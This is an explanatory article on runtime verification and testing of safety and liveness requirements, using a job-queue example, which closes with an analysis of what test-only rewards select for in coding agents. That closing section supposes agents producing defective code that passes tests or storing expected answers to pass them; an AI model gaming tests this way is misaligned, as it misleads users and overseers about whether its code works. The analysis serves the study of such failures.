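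An observer who knows the program can reach more verdicts. Bollig describes a system that emits p for some time, then either r or an error signal once, and then only p forever. An observer who knows this and sees r can confirm that no error will ever occur. Without this knowledge, the observer would have to consider every continuation and could not rule out a later error.

Bauer proved that checking whether a formula is BLS monitorable is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution, so there is probably no quick check that works for every formula.

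### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

In 1990, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli classified properties by how they combine "always" and "eventually". In this table, p is a condition we can check on the prefix so far.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □p | No job ever has two holders. |
| Guarantee | ◇p | Job 58 eventually finishes. |
| Obligation | "and" and "or" combinations of safety and guarantee | No job ever has two holders, and job 58 eventually finishes. |
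| Recurrence | □◇p | Worker 3 takes a job infinitely often. |
| Persistence | ◇□p | From some point on, no job fails. |
| Reactivity | "and" and "or" combinations of recurrence and persistence | If worker 3 asks for jobs infinitely often, it gets jobs infinitely often. |

Obligation contains safety and guarantee, recurrence and persistence each contain obligation, and reactivity contains all the others. This classification differs from the division into safety and liveness, since liveness properties can belong to different classes. For example, "job 58 eventually finishes" and "worker 3 takes a job infinitely often" are both liveness properties, but a finite run can confirm only the first.

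All obligation properties are BLS monitorable, because they are finite combinations of safety and guarantee properties. Some properties outside the obligation class are not BLS monitorable, such as the recurrence example about worker 3, for which every prefix is ugly. Amjad and colleagues construct others that are BLS monitorable by taking a property that is not an obligation property and adding "or c occurs", where c is a new event.

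For the job queue, this construction can give the requirement "worker 3 takes a job infinitely often, or an operator shuts the queue down". No prefix is ugly, because a shutdown at any point would satisfy the requirement. But the only verdict a monitor can give is "true", so it will never report a fault, even if worker 3 never gets another job and nobody shuts the queue down. A developer who wants to catch faults should ask which violations have bad prefixes, as well as whether the property is BLS monitorable.

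### Requirements that compare runs

In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperties* for requirements on a program's whole set of executions. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Schneider and Lamport, 2021) defines a property as a predicate on individual executions and a hyperproperty as a predicate on sets of executions. Equivalently, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, and a program has it if the set of all the program's executions is one of those sets.

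Suppose the job queue has a public status page, but the contents of each job are secret. Users don't want the secrets to affect the page. A strict version of this requirement is that any two runs with the same public inputs show the same public page, even if their secrets differ.

No set P of executions can express this secrecy requirement through the condition E ⊆ P. Suppose the secret is one bit and the page shows one bit. One program always shows 0 and another always shows 1. Both keep the secret, so P would have to contain all their runs, which together cover every combination of secret and page. A third program shows the secret itself. Its runs are also in P, so it would meet the condition while publishing the secret.

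Two finite runs can show that a program violates the strict requirement. The program fails if the public inputs are the same but the page shows "finished after 3 steps" with one secret and "finished after 7 steps" with another. Neither run shows a violation on its own. The strict requirement also forbids differences that come only from the schedule, so a failure doesn't always mean that the secret has leaked.

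A more lenient version allows the schedule to affect the page, but requires that any page that can appear with one secret can also appear with every other secret. Without knowledge of the code, no finite number of runs can refute this, because a page that has appeared with one secret but not yet with another may still appear with the other in the next run.

"The mean response time over all runs is at most two seconds" is also a hyperproperty. No single run is a counterexample, even one that takes ten seconds, because enough faster runs can bring the mean down. A tester who samples many independent runs may still obtain strong statistical evidence against it. If the team instead means the long-run average within one endless run, the requirement is an ordinary property, but no finite prefix can settle it because later responses can raise or lower the average.

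In the table below, "always" in the "refute" column means that every violating run has a bad prefix, and "always" in the "confirm" column means that every satisfying run has a good prefix. A refutation shows that the program violates the requirement, but a confirmation shows only that the observed run satisfies it. The table applies when the tester doesn't know the code.

| Class | Example | Can a finite observation refute it? | Can a finite observation confirm it? |
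|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | A worker takes the first job within 100 steps. | Always | Always |
| Safety | No job ever has two holders. | Always | Sometimes, but not in this example |
| Guarantee | Job 58 eventually finishes. | Sometimes, but not in this example | Always |
| Liveness (except the property that every execution satisfies) | Job 58 eventually finishes. | Never | Sometimes, as in this example |
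| Morbidity (except the property that no execution satisfies) | No job ever has two holders. | Sometimes, as in this example | Never |
| Both liveness and morbidity | Every submitted job eventually finishes. | Never | Never |
| Obligation | No job ever has two holders, and job 58 eventually finishes. | Sometimes, here by a double take | Sometimes, but not in this example |
| Weakly but not BLS monitorable | The rover's formula | Sometimes | Sometimes |
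| Hyperproperty comparing two runs | Runs with the same public inputs show the same public page. | Not with one run, but with two | Not while untested inputs or schedules remain |
| Hyperproperty about an average | The mean response time over all runs is at most two seconds. | No, though many runs can give statistical evidence | No, though many runs can give statistical evidence |

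## How do testers look for liveness failures in practice?

A finite run can't refute requirement L, that every submitted job eventually finishes, but teams still need to find the queues that lose jobs. Their tools raise an alarm after monitoring a program for a finite time. Each tool relies on an assumption about the unobserved part of the run to conclude that a job will never finish, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

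### Random walks from a suspicious state

*Life, Death, and the Critical Transition* (Killian, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) presents MaceMC, which tests distributed systems, where several computers, or nodes, cooperate by sending messages. MaceMC runs all the nodes and a simulated network inside one program, so it controls which event happens next and can replay any run exactly.

The tester supplies a condition p that should always eventually be true. For a test that submits 100 jobs and then no more, p could be "every submitted job has finished". There are then three kinds of state:

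- A *live* state satisfies p.
- A *transient* state does not satisfy p, but the program can still reach a live state from it.
- A *dead* state does not satisfy p, and the program can no longer reach a live state.

Only continuations that the program can produce count here, so a queue that has permanently lost the record of job B is in a dead state.

"The program never enters a dead state" is a safety property, but testers can rarely write it in a usable form, because they would have to know the bug already. For example, Killian and colleagues tested a message-delivery protocol whose liveness property was that eventually no message is still waiting for an acknowledgement. The matching safety property would have to list every place where a waiting message, or its acknowledgement, may legitimately be at any moment.

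MaceMC therefore has to guess which states are dead:

1. It tries every possible sequence of events up to a depth of about 25 to 30. This covers many awkward combinations of early failures, but most systems need far more steps to reach their first live state.
2. From the end of each sequence it continues with a random walk, picking events at random for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. If the walk never reaches a live state, MaceMC reports a suspected violation.
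3. It then looks for the *critical transition*, the step that takes the program from a state where recovery is possible to a dead one. To judge a state, it starts up to k new random walks there and labels the state dead if none of them reaches a live state.

The third step uses a binary search. If walks from state 4,096 recover and walks from state 8,192 do not, MaceMC tests the state halfway between them, and twelve such tests are enough to find the critical transition. The programmer then sees this transition beside a similar run that recovered.

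In RandTree, which connects nodes in a tree, node C asked to join and node A accepted it, but C restarted before A's reply arrived. The critical transition occurred when C received the reply and ignored it. C later joined under node D, so A and D both listed C as their child forever. In the similar run that recovered, C had already started to join again when the reply came, and C told A to remove it. The programmers fixed the bug by making C send this message in both situations.

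A "dead" label means only that k random walks failed to recover. Killian and colleagues usually set k between 20 and 60. By the rule of three, 60 failed walks are compatible with a recovery chance of up to about 5% per walk. If the chance is 1%, all 60 walks will fail 55% of the time. They call states that recover this rarely "near dead". With 60 walks they never saw MaceMC place the critical transition too early, but with 20 it was occasionally off by up to two steps. The walks also have to be long enough. In a sample from the four systems, every run reached a live state within 10,000 steps, so a run of 80,000 steps without one would be very unusual.

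Random walks also involve something like a fairness assumption. MaceMC will usually miss the loop in which worker 2 retries job B forever while worker 3 stays idle, because the loop never enters a dead state and a random walk would soon give worker 3 a turn.

| System | What it does | Liveness bugs | Safety bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaceTransport | Delivers messages reliably | 5 | 6 |
| RandTree | Connects nodes in a tree | 12 | 5 |
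| Pastry | Arranges nodes in a ring | 5 | 0 |
| Chord | Arranges nodes in a ring | 9 | 10 |

Chord was a new implementation, but programmers had already debugged the other three by hand. They had run Pastry for three years and knew that some nodes couldn't rejoin the ring after restarting, but they had never managed to reproduce the fault. MaceMC traced it to join messages that Pastry forwarded to nodes outside the ring. People had to check every suspected violation, and by the time of the paper they had found no false alarms.

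### Stopping the faults

TigerBeetle is a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, called replicas. Its developers test it in a simulator. At every tick of a simulated clock, the simulator may crash or restart a replica, drop a network packet or corrupt a disk operation. This works well for testing safety, because the data must stay consistent however bad the conditions are.

TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* explains that the same random faults hide liveness bugs, because the simulator also keeps repairing the faults. In the job queue, suppose worker 2 hangs while holding job 58, and the test restarts each worker every few seconds. The restart releases job 58, another worker finishes it, and the log looks normal. In production, nobody restarts worker 2, so the customer waits forever.

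TigerBeetle once had a bug of this kind. Suppose replica A can send messages but not receive them. Because A receives nothing from the primary, the replica in charge, it requests a change of primary, and replicas B and C switch too. A can't receive messages from the new primary either, so it requests another change, and the cluster never resumes processing transactions. In the simulator, the faulty connection would have healed after a while and ended the cycle before anyone noticed.

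Testers can't require progress while faults continue, because even a correct cluster stops if most of its replicas are down. The developers of Chubby, Google's lock service, therefore tested it in two modes. According to *What's Live?* (2020), operations may fail in safety mode as long as the system stays consistent, but they must all complete in liveness mode.

TigerBeetle's simulator now starts in a safety mode, with random faults, and later switches to a liveness mode. It picks a core of replicas just large enough for the cluster to work, restarts any of them that are down, and repairs the network between them. It makes all faults outside the core permanent, so that the core can't make progress only because another replica happened to come back. The core must then process every transaction, whatever the other replicas do.

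This exposed a bug in how replicas recover missing log entries. Replica A lacked entries 5 and 6, B lacked only 5, and C lacked only 6. A alternated its requests between B and C to spread the load, but every request for entry 5 happened to go to B and every request for entry 6 to C, so A recovered neither. A restart would have reset A's counter and broken the pattern, so safety mode would not have caught the bug.

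The test fails if the core has not caught up when a timeout expires. Strictly, a failure shows only that the core missed a deadline. Concluding that it would never catch up assumes that a healthy core would have done so by then. That assumption is more plausible here than under random faults, because the simulator has removed the usual outside causes of delay. TigerBeetle reports that the new mode found new bugs but does not say how many.

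### Finding a repeated state in real programs

A deterministic program that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same steps forever. A 2018 extension of KLEE, a tool for *symbolic execution*, looks for such loops in ordinary programs. KLEE runs a program on symbols instead of particular inputs. At a branch such as "if x < 5", it follows both paths and records what each one implies about x, so it can cover many inputs at once.

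The extension checks that a program always eventually reads more input or terminates, a requirement that fits most programs. Printing output does not count as progress, because a stuck program may keep printing status messages. The extension treats the program as deterministic between reads, so if the program's entire state (all its memory and registers) occurs twice without a read in between, it will loop forever. Comparing entire memories would take too long, so the extension computes a 256-bit fingerprint of each state and compares the fingerprints.

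The tool's alarm means that the program will never read input or stop again. This follows from the repeated state without any estimate of probabilities, provided that KLEE models the operating system correctly and no two different states have the same fingerprint. A shared fingerprint is less likely than a hardware error during the analysis.

The extension found five previously unknown bugs in 354 command-line tools from GNU, BusyBox and toybox. Two were in `tail`, one in `ptx` and two in the `hush` shell. All five had been in the code for at least seven years, and four for more than 16. The maintainers confirmed and fixed the bugs. The extension also flagged `yes`, which is meant to print the same line until the user stops it, so a correct alarm does not always indicate a bug.

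The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. If a stuck program increments a 64-bit counter on every turn of its loop, its state will not repeat in any practical amount of time. Even a loop whose state does repeat can be hard to reach. The extension found the `ptx` bug in only 9 of 30 attempts lasting up to 24 hours each.

### Monitors that run hot

P#, a programming framework from Microsoft, and its successor Coyote let developers specify when a program must make progress by writing a monitor that is either *hot* or *cold*. Deligiannis, Ganapathy and colleagues (2020), in *Building Reliable Cloud Services Using P# (Experience Report)*, give the example of a storage system that must keep three copies of its data. The monitor turns hot when a copy fails and cold when there are three again. P# controls the order of events, as MaceMC does, and looks for a run in which the monitor stays hot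 for an "infinite" time, which it judges by a heuristic.

One such heuristic is a *temperature*, which rises by one in each hot state and returns to zero in a cold one. The tool raises an alarm when the temperature reaches a threshold. The threshold is a deadline counted in steps, so concluding that the run will never reach a cold state assumes that no correct run stays hot that long. A false alarm can also come from the monitor. If a monitor for the job queue is hot whenever any job is open, it may stay hot forever on a busy queue even though every job finishes, so the tester needs a separate monitor for each job.

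Engineers at Microsoft used P# to rewrite part of Azure Batch, a service that schedules computing jobs. Deligiannis and colleagues report that P# found hundreds of bugs, and that the new version ran for over a year with no reported bugs in the features tested with P#. They do not say how many of the bugs P# found were liveness bugs.

In *Liveness Checking of the HotStuff Protocol Family*, Decouchant, Ozkan and Zhou (2023) measured how often such alarms are wrong. HotStuff is a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. It has a proof of liveness, so an alarm is probably false. A simplified version, 2-Phase HotStuff, has a known flaw in which computers lock onto conflicting blocks and never agree.

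They compared temperature with ordinary timeouts and with a search for lassos. These are the results for runs of 20 rounds:

| Method | HotStuff runs flagged | 2-Phase HotStuff runs flagged | False alarms among those in 2-Phase HotStuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest timeout | 95.7% | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| Longest timeout | 90.6% | 46.5% | 77.9% |
| Temperature, threshold 5 | 0% | 1.92% | 0% |
| Temperature, threshold 15 | not tested | 0.17% | 0% |
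| Lasso search | 0% | 2.04% | 0% |

The timeouts did badly largely because the tests split the network into parts, and in many runs too few computers could communicate to agree on anything. The timeouts reported these runs as protocol failures. TigerBeetle's liveness mode avoids the problem by repairing a core group of computers, large enough to reach agreement, before it checks for progress.

The better results for temperature depend on a narrow definition of "hot". The system is hot only if correct computers hold conflicting locks, no locked block can still win enough votes, and some correct computer has not executed a block. Decouchant and colleagues chose what to record with the known flaws in mind, so a liveness bug of another kind might never make the system hot. All the alarms at threshold 5 were real, but raising the threshold to 15 lost about nine in ten of them, because few runs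 of 20 rounds stayed hot for that long.

The lasso search's results are less certain than those of the KLEE extension because it compares only the latest blocks that each computer has prepared, locked and executed, rather than the whole state. It also combines steps from different runs into one graph, so it may find a loop that no single run can follow. On an early version of a third protocol, Sync HotStuff, 3.4% of the search's alarms were false.

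### Turning liveness into safety

Biere, Artho and Schuppan's 2002 reduction saves a program's state and checks whether the program returns to that state without the good event happening in between. It uses a *model checker* instead of a test. A model checker is a tool that examines every state a model of the program can reach.

Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this to C programs in *Circuit-Based Program Verification*. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a starts at 1 and b is an input. As long as a ≤ b, the program reads a new input into a and replaces b with the remainder of b + 1 divided by 3. To find out whether the program always stops, the tool adds three things to it:

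- a second copy of every variable, including the program's current position in the code
- a flag that records whether the program has saved its state
- an extra input, "save", which can be on or off at each step

The first time "save" is on, the program copies its current state and sets the flag, and the copy never changes after that. The forbidden state is one in which the flag is set and the current state equals the copy. The checker tries "save" at every step. Here is the run that it finds, observed each time the program reaches the top of its loop:

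| Visit | Latest input | a | b | Saved values of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, into b | 1 | 1 | none yet; "save" is on |
| 2 | 1, into a | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, into a | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, into a | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |

On the fourth visit, the state equals the copy. If the inputs 1, 0, 1 keep repeating, the program never stops. For a good event other than termination, the tool adds another flag that records whether the event has happened since the save, and forbids a return to the saved state only if the event has not happened.

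This method is exact for a program with finitely many states. Any loop the checker finds refutes the liveness property, and a proof that the forbidden state is unreachable shows that the property holds.

A program with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and the second copy doubles the memory, which can square that number. In 2024, Xia, Cimatti and colleagues introduced rlive in *Avoiding the Shoals*. The algorithm does without the copy and instead runs a safety checker on a series of smaller problems.

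rlive can check a requirement such as "from some point on, no worker puts job B back on the queue". A standard translation turns any requirement in linear-time temporal logic into this form. rlive first checks whether the program can reach a state in which a worker puts B back. If so, it checks whether the program can go from there to another such state, and so on. If the same state comes up twice in this chain, rlive has found a loop that violates the requirement. If the chain can't continue, the safety checker supplies a set of states that the program can't leave and from which workers can't keep putting B back forever. Xia and colleagues call these states *shoals*, and rlive avoids them in later searches. Once every way to put B back leads into the shoals, rlive has proved the requirement.

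Given an hour for each of 223 hardware benchmarks, the best version of rlive solved 159 and the 2002 reduction solved 139. Most of the difference came from counterexamples, of which rlive found 93 and the reduction found 74. Rlive proved 66 properties and the reduction proved 65. Running both in parallel would have solved 172 benchmarks.

Recent tools extend this approach to more kinds of program. *A Modular Program-Transformation Framework for Reducing Specifications to Reachability* (2025) describes how to make the reduction in a program's source code, so that a tool that checks whether a program can reach an error can also look for endless loops. *Fast Ramsey Quantifier Elimination in LIRA (with applications to liveness checking)* (Lichtner, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems with infinitely many states. Its tool, REAL, can look for an infinite series of states in which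 each one can reach all the later ones, instead of a state that repeats. A queue that retries job B forever and counts its attempts produces such a series, although its state never repeats.

Chien and colleagues' tool, CPV, translates C programs into circuit descriptions and passes these to model checkers built for hardware. Of six tools run on 1,993 termination problems from a 2026 software verification competition, CPV solved the second most. It can't yet handle concurrent programs, so a tester couldn't use it on the four-worker job queue.

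## What does rewarding only passed tests select for?

Testers use tools such as MaceMC and TigerBeetle's simulator to find failures, whereas a coding agent in training is rewarded when its code passes the tests. A *test-passing optimizer* is any training process, search procedure or coding agent whose reward or stopping rule depends only on test results. Identifying which programs earn the same reward is a useful first step in predicting which ones it is likely to produce.

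### Programs that earn the same reward

Suppose the trainer has m tests, each running for at most N steps. Running a program on them gives m prefixes, α₁ to αₘ, and the reward is some function r(α₁, …, αₘ). Two programs that produce the same m prefixes therefore earn the same reward, whatever r is. If the schedule varies randomly, two programs that produce the same prefixes with the same probabilities earn the same reward on average.

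The all-or-nothing reward that trainers commonly use for coding agents and the share of tests passed are both such functions. The argument no longer applies if the trainer also rewards something outside the logs, such as a reviewer's opinion of the code.

Here are five versions of the job queue and their rewards under the 60-second script with its 100 jobs.

| Version of the queue | Has S? | Has L? | Reward |
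|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, finishes the 100 jobs in 50 seconds | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Lets two workers take the same job, but only when there are 101 jobs | No | Yes | 1 |
| Stops for ever after job 10,000 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Reads and writes the "holder" field in separate steps | No | Yes | 1, unless two workers collide during the test |
| Correct, but needs 75 seconds for the 100 jobs | Yes | Yes | 0 |

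Requirement S is that no two workers ever hold the same job at once. A violation lowers the reward only if a test supplies an input and a schedule that lead to it, the violation happens before the test stops, and the log records it.

No prefix can show a violation of requirement L, that every submitted job eventually finishes. Such a violation can lose a queue its reward only through the deadline, and the slow but correct queue also loses its reward that way. The script therefore rewards finishing the 100 tested jobs within 60 seconds without a recorded double take. Unlike S and L, this property is finitary, meaning that it can always be decided within a known number of steps.

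### Indifference and pressure

Rewarding only passed tests doesn't necessarily push an agent towards faulty programs. Suppose an agent writes queue A in 3% of its attempts and queue B in 1%, and both always pass. If we keep only the programs that pass, we divide both percentages by the overall chance of passing, so A is still three times as likely as B.

The same is true of a common training method that balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its ideal result multiplies the original probability of each program by e^(r/β), where r is the program's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Programs with equal rewards get the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. In real training, adjusting a neural network to make A more likely also changes the probability of similar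 programs, so the ratio between A and B may change, but not because of a difference in their rewards.

So other factors determine which passing program the agent writes. One is the search procedure, since an agent that makes small edits and stops at the first pass may end with a different queue from one that drafts ten designs. Another is what the model learned earlier. If most of the job queues in its training data use a lock, the agent will tend to write a lock even when no test requires one. Written instructions, such as "use the database's own locking", also matter. An agent rewarded only for passing tests might therefore write correct queues almost every time, but only measurements of real agents can show how often it does.

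Indifference turns into pressure when a program that violates the requirement is easier to find, shorter or faster than a correct one.

Suppose locks are hard to get right, and four in five attempts to write one cause a deadlock, which fails the test at the 60-second deadline. Of the programs written without a lock, four in five pass. A passing program gets a reward of 1 either way, but the average reward is 0.2 with a lock and 0.8 without. Training strengthens habits that get more reward, so it will tend to make locks rarer.

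Length can have a similar effect. A queue needs code to release a hung worker's jobs, or those jobs will never finish. If no test makes a worker hang, this code never runs during testing, but writing it still uses part of the agent's limited budget for each attempt and gives the agent one more place to make a mistake.

Speed can create the strongest pressure toward faulty programs. If a correct queue takes 70 seconds because it waits for the lock, and a queue without a lock takes 50, a time limit between the two makes the correct queue fail the script, while the faulty one usually passes. The faulty queue then earns more reward than the correct one.

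Rewarding only passed tests can also favour correct programs. For example, a function that sorts any list is much shorter than one that stores the right answer for each of 10,000 tested lists, so a limit on program length would favour the general function.

### Choosing from a thousand candidates

Even without any pressure to pass the tests, most of the programs that pass may be defective. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent picks at random from 1,000 candidate queues. Ten are correct, 90 are defective but pass the tests, and 900 fail. Removing the 900 failures leaves 100 candidates, which raises the chance of picking a correct queue from 1% to 10%, but 90% of the queues that pass are still defective.

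More attempts don't improve that ratio. If the agent draws candidates until one passes, or until it has used up its attempts, the results are as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct queue | Ends with a defective queue | Ends with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 58.6% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 89.5% | 0.5% |
| No limit | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling is general. If tests sometimes pass wrong solutions, drawing more solutions can't make those false passes less likely, so accuracy has an upper limit whatever the computing budget. They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm done by wrong solutions that pass.

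Allowing only a small number of attempts per task can be best. Suppose an agent has 500 easy tasks, on which each attempt is correct half the time and passes with a defect 5% of the time. It also has 500 hard tasks, on which it is never correct and still passes with a defect 5% of the time. The first attempt produces 250 correct programs and 50 defective ones that pass. By the fifth attempt, the agent has finished nearly all the easy tasks, so it adds only about 10 correct programs and 21 defective ones. If a defective program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after three attempts.

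A better model usually has a higher ceiling on the accuracy it can reach through repeated attempts. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with limited test coverage, Stroebl and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between a model's single-attempt accuracy and its rate of false passes. They concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result, that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often.

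A stronger model can give users fewer defective programs while the defects that remain are harder for the tests to catch. In the invented example, 90 of the 990 wrong candidates pass, or 9%. Suppose a stronger model writes 800 correct candidates and 200 wrong ones, and 40 of the wrong ones pass. That is 20% of its wrong candidates, but only 40 of its 840 passing candidates are wrong, or about 5%.

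*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also reports that using more language models to judge an answer can increase the chance of accepting a wrong one if the models tend to miss the same errors.

Measurements from before coding agents suggest that nine defective programs that pass the tests for each correct one is not extreme. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined SPR and Prophet, two systems that repair a program by generating many patches and keeping those that pass its tests. The study covered 69 defects and set up the search in 16 ways for each. A search space typically contained at most one correct patch. Patches that passed the tests were about ten times as common as correct ones when the tests were strong, and 100 to 1,000 times as common when they were weak. These figures show how much the ratio depends on the tests, but they don't carry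 over to language models, because SPR and Prophet chose edits from a restricted set.

### Why the rule of three fails after selection

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean runs. The bound depends on a bad program being unlikely to pass every run. If a queue has a double take in 1% of runs, the chance that 300 independent runs are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

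Now suppose that an agent writes 100 versions of the queue, one after another, and runs each of them 300 times. Every version has a double take in 1% of runs. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean log, so the chance that at least one of the 100 gets one is

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The agent will almost certainly end with 300 clean runs and a queue that fails once in a hundred runs. A user who sees only the final log can't tell this apart from a single version that passed on the first try.

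A correction is possible if the user knows how many versions the agent tried. With at most k versions and n fresh runs for each, the condition for a surprising result becomes k(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p ≈ (3 + ln k)/n.

For k = 100 and n = 300, the limit rises from 1% to about 2.5%. This is a modest increase for a hundred attempts, but it depends on the inputs being fresh. If the agent reruns the same inputs and reads the log each time, it can fit the program to those inputs. In the extreme case, the program stores the expected answers, so it passes every time and may fail on every other input. Counting the versions tried then gives no useful limit.

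### What held-out tests restore

*Held-out tests* are tests that the optimizer never sees, used to judge its result. Suppose the agent has finished its queue and can't change it, and the evaluator then draws m new runs at random from real use. The queue wasn't selected for passing these runs, so the rule of three applies again, with a limit of 3/m.

In the example with 1,000 candidates, a queue that passed the original tests had a 10% chance of being correct. If each defective queue fails in 2% of real runs, its chance of passing 150 held-out runs is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%. About four of the 90 defective queues that passed the original tests would then pass the held-out runs too, along with the ten correct ones, so a queue that passes both sets has about a 70% chance of being correct. With 500 held-out runs, that chance is above 99.9%.

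If the defects show up in only one run in 100,000, however, nearly all 90 defective queues will pass 500 held-out runs, so the probability of correctness barely rises above 10%.

The held-out tests are also fresh only the first time they are used. If the developer keeps sending the agent back to try again until the queue passes them, the developer is selecting on those tests, even if the agent never sees them. With 100 rounds, the calculation for the 100 versions applies again.

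Held-out tests are also finite. If they all stop after 60 seconds, a queue that loses jobs only in the second minute will pass them, even if the evaluator kept them secret.

### When a learner can satisfy a temporal-logic objective

A trainer might try to avoid these problems by making S or L itself the objective. Researchers have studied this idea in a more abstract setting, where an agent acts in an environment and each action leads to the next state with a probability the agent doesn't know. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The objective is a formula of temporal logic, and the value of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula.

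The usual guarantee in this field is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and an allowed failure probability d. After a finite number of samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − d, output a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, d and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

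Yang and colleagues proved that a temporal-logic objective is learnable with this guarantee if and only if it is finitary.

Their proof uses the two environments in which the agent doesn't know which action leads to the goal and which to the dead end, each with probability p per attempt. It goes as follows:

1. After N samples, the probability that the agent has never left the starting state is at least (1 − p)^N.
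2. If it hasn't left, its observations fit both environments equally well. No policy is near-optimal in both, so in at least one of them the agent picks a bad policy with probability at least one half.
3. In that environment, the total probability of failure is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N. The guarantee requires this to be at most d.

Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ log(2d)/log(1 − p).

For d = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p = 0.000001. The required number grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no number chosen without knowing p is enough for every environment.

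Yang and colleagues extend this from "eventually reach the goal" to every objective that isn't finitary by finding a run whose verdict could still change after any number of steps. For requirement S, they use a run in which workers take jobs properly for ever, which satisfies S but would violate it if a double take occurred at any point. They then build an environment that repeats the proper behaviour until an action takes effect, which happens with probability p per step. One action makes the proper behaviour permanent, and the other causes a double take. For a guarantee property, which a finite prefix can always confirm when it holds, they use a run that violates the property but could still satisfy it if the run continued differently after any step. Any objective that isn't finitary has a run of one kind or the other.

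Finitary objectives are learnable because rare events hardly affect them. If the objective covers 100 steps, an event with a probability of one in a million per step changes the result in at most one run in 10,000. A learner can ignore it and still be within the tolerance. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends this result to numerical objectives, proving that they are learnable if they are *uniformly continuous*. This means that for any tolerance, there is a fixed number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the objective's value by no more than that tolerance.

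Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of success rose steeply. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples such an algorithm will need.

### Safety objectives fail too

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives.

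Suppose an agent has to stay in a safe state forever. One action always keeps it there, and another lets it slip out once in a million steps on average. If each action is tried a thousand times, there is a 99.9% chance that the results will look identical. Yet an agent that keeps choosing the second action forever will slip out with probability 1.

These theorems are about policies in unknown environments, so they bear on coding agents only by analogy. In both settings, a finite number of observations may fail to distinguish two systems that differ only in a rare event. But a coding agent doesn't have to learn the probability of a double take from samples. It can write a lock that makes double takes impossible, and someone can check the lock by reading the code. The theorems also describe the worst case over all environments, and a learner would do well in many of those environments. They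 don't imply that agents trained on tests will write queues that lack S or L.

### Translating temporal logic into reward

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of numerical rewards, so many researchers have tried to translate formulas into rewards. The sum is usually *discounted*, meaning that a reward received after k steps is multiplied by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards because late rewards count for so little that a learner can safely ignore the distant future.

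For the same reason, an exact translation is impossible. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward works for "eventually reach the goal" if one has to choose it without knowing the environment's probabilities. A translation works if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Their proof compares a quick but risky policy with a slow but certain one. We can do the same for a single job, with a reward of 1 when it finishes and γ = 0.99:

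- A careful procedure always finishes the job, at step 100. Its value is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.
- A hasty procedure finishes the job at step 10 half the time and otherwise loses it. Its value is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45.

Training on this reward favours the hasty procedure, even though it loses half the jobs. With γ = 0.999, the careful procedure has the higher value, 0.90 against 0.50. But if the careful procedure needs 1,000 steps, its value falls to 0.37 and training favours the hasty one again. Discounting works like a gradual deadline, and for any γ, some correct procedure is too slow to be favoured. More elaborate rewards don't help, because the theorem holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety objectives.

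An alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, which gives late rewards the same weight as early ones. For "eventually reach the goal", the agent gets 0 per step until it reaches the goal and 1 afterwards. For a safety objective, it gets 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. In both cases the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the objective, so Alur and colleagues could prove the translation exact.

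A requirement that something happen infinitely often is harder to reward correctly. Suppose that worker 3 must get a job infinitely often, and that the reward is 1 each time it does. A policy that gives it one job every million steps satisfies the requirement with certainty, but averages only 0.000001. A policy that is equally likely to give it a job at every step or never to give it one has the higher average, 0.5, even though it satisfies the requirement only half the time. Alur and colleagues proved that no finite-memory reward rule based only on whether the event happens at each step can avoid this problem in every environment.

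Earlier work left open whether a rule that could also use the environment's states and the agent's actions would do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that it would and gave an exact translation from any temporal-logic objective to a long-run average reward.

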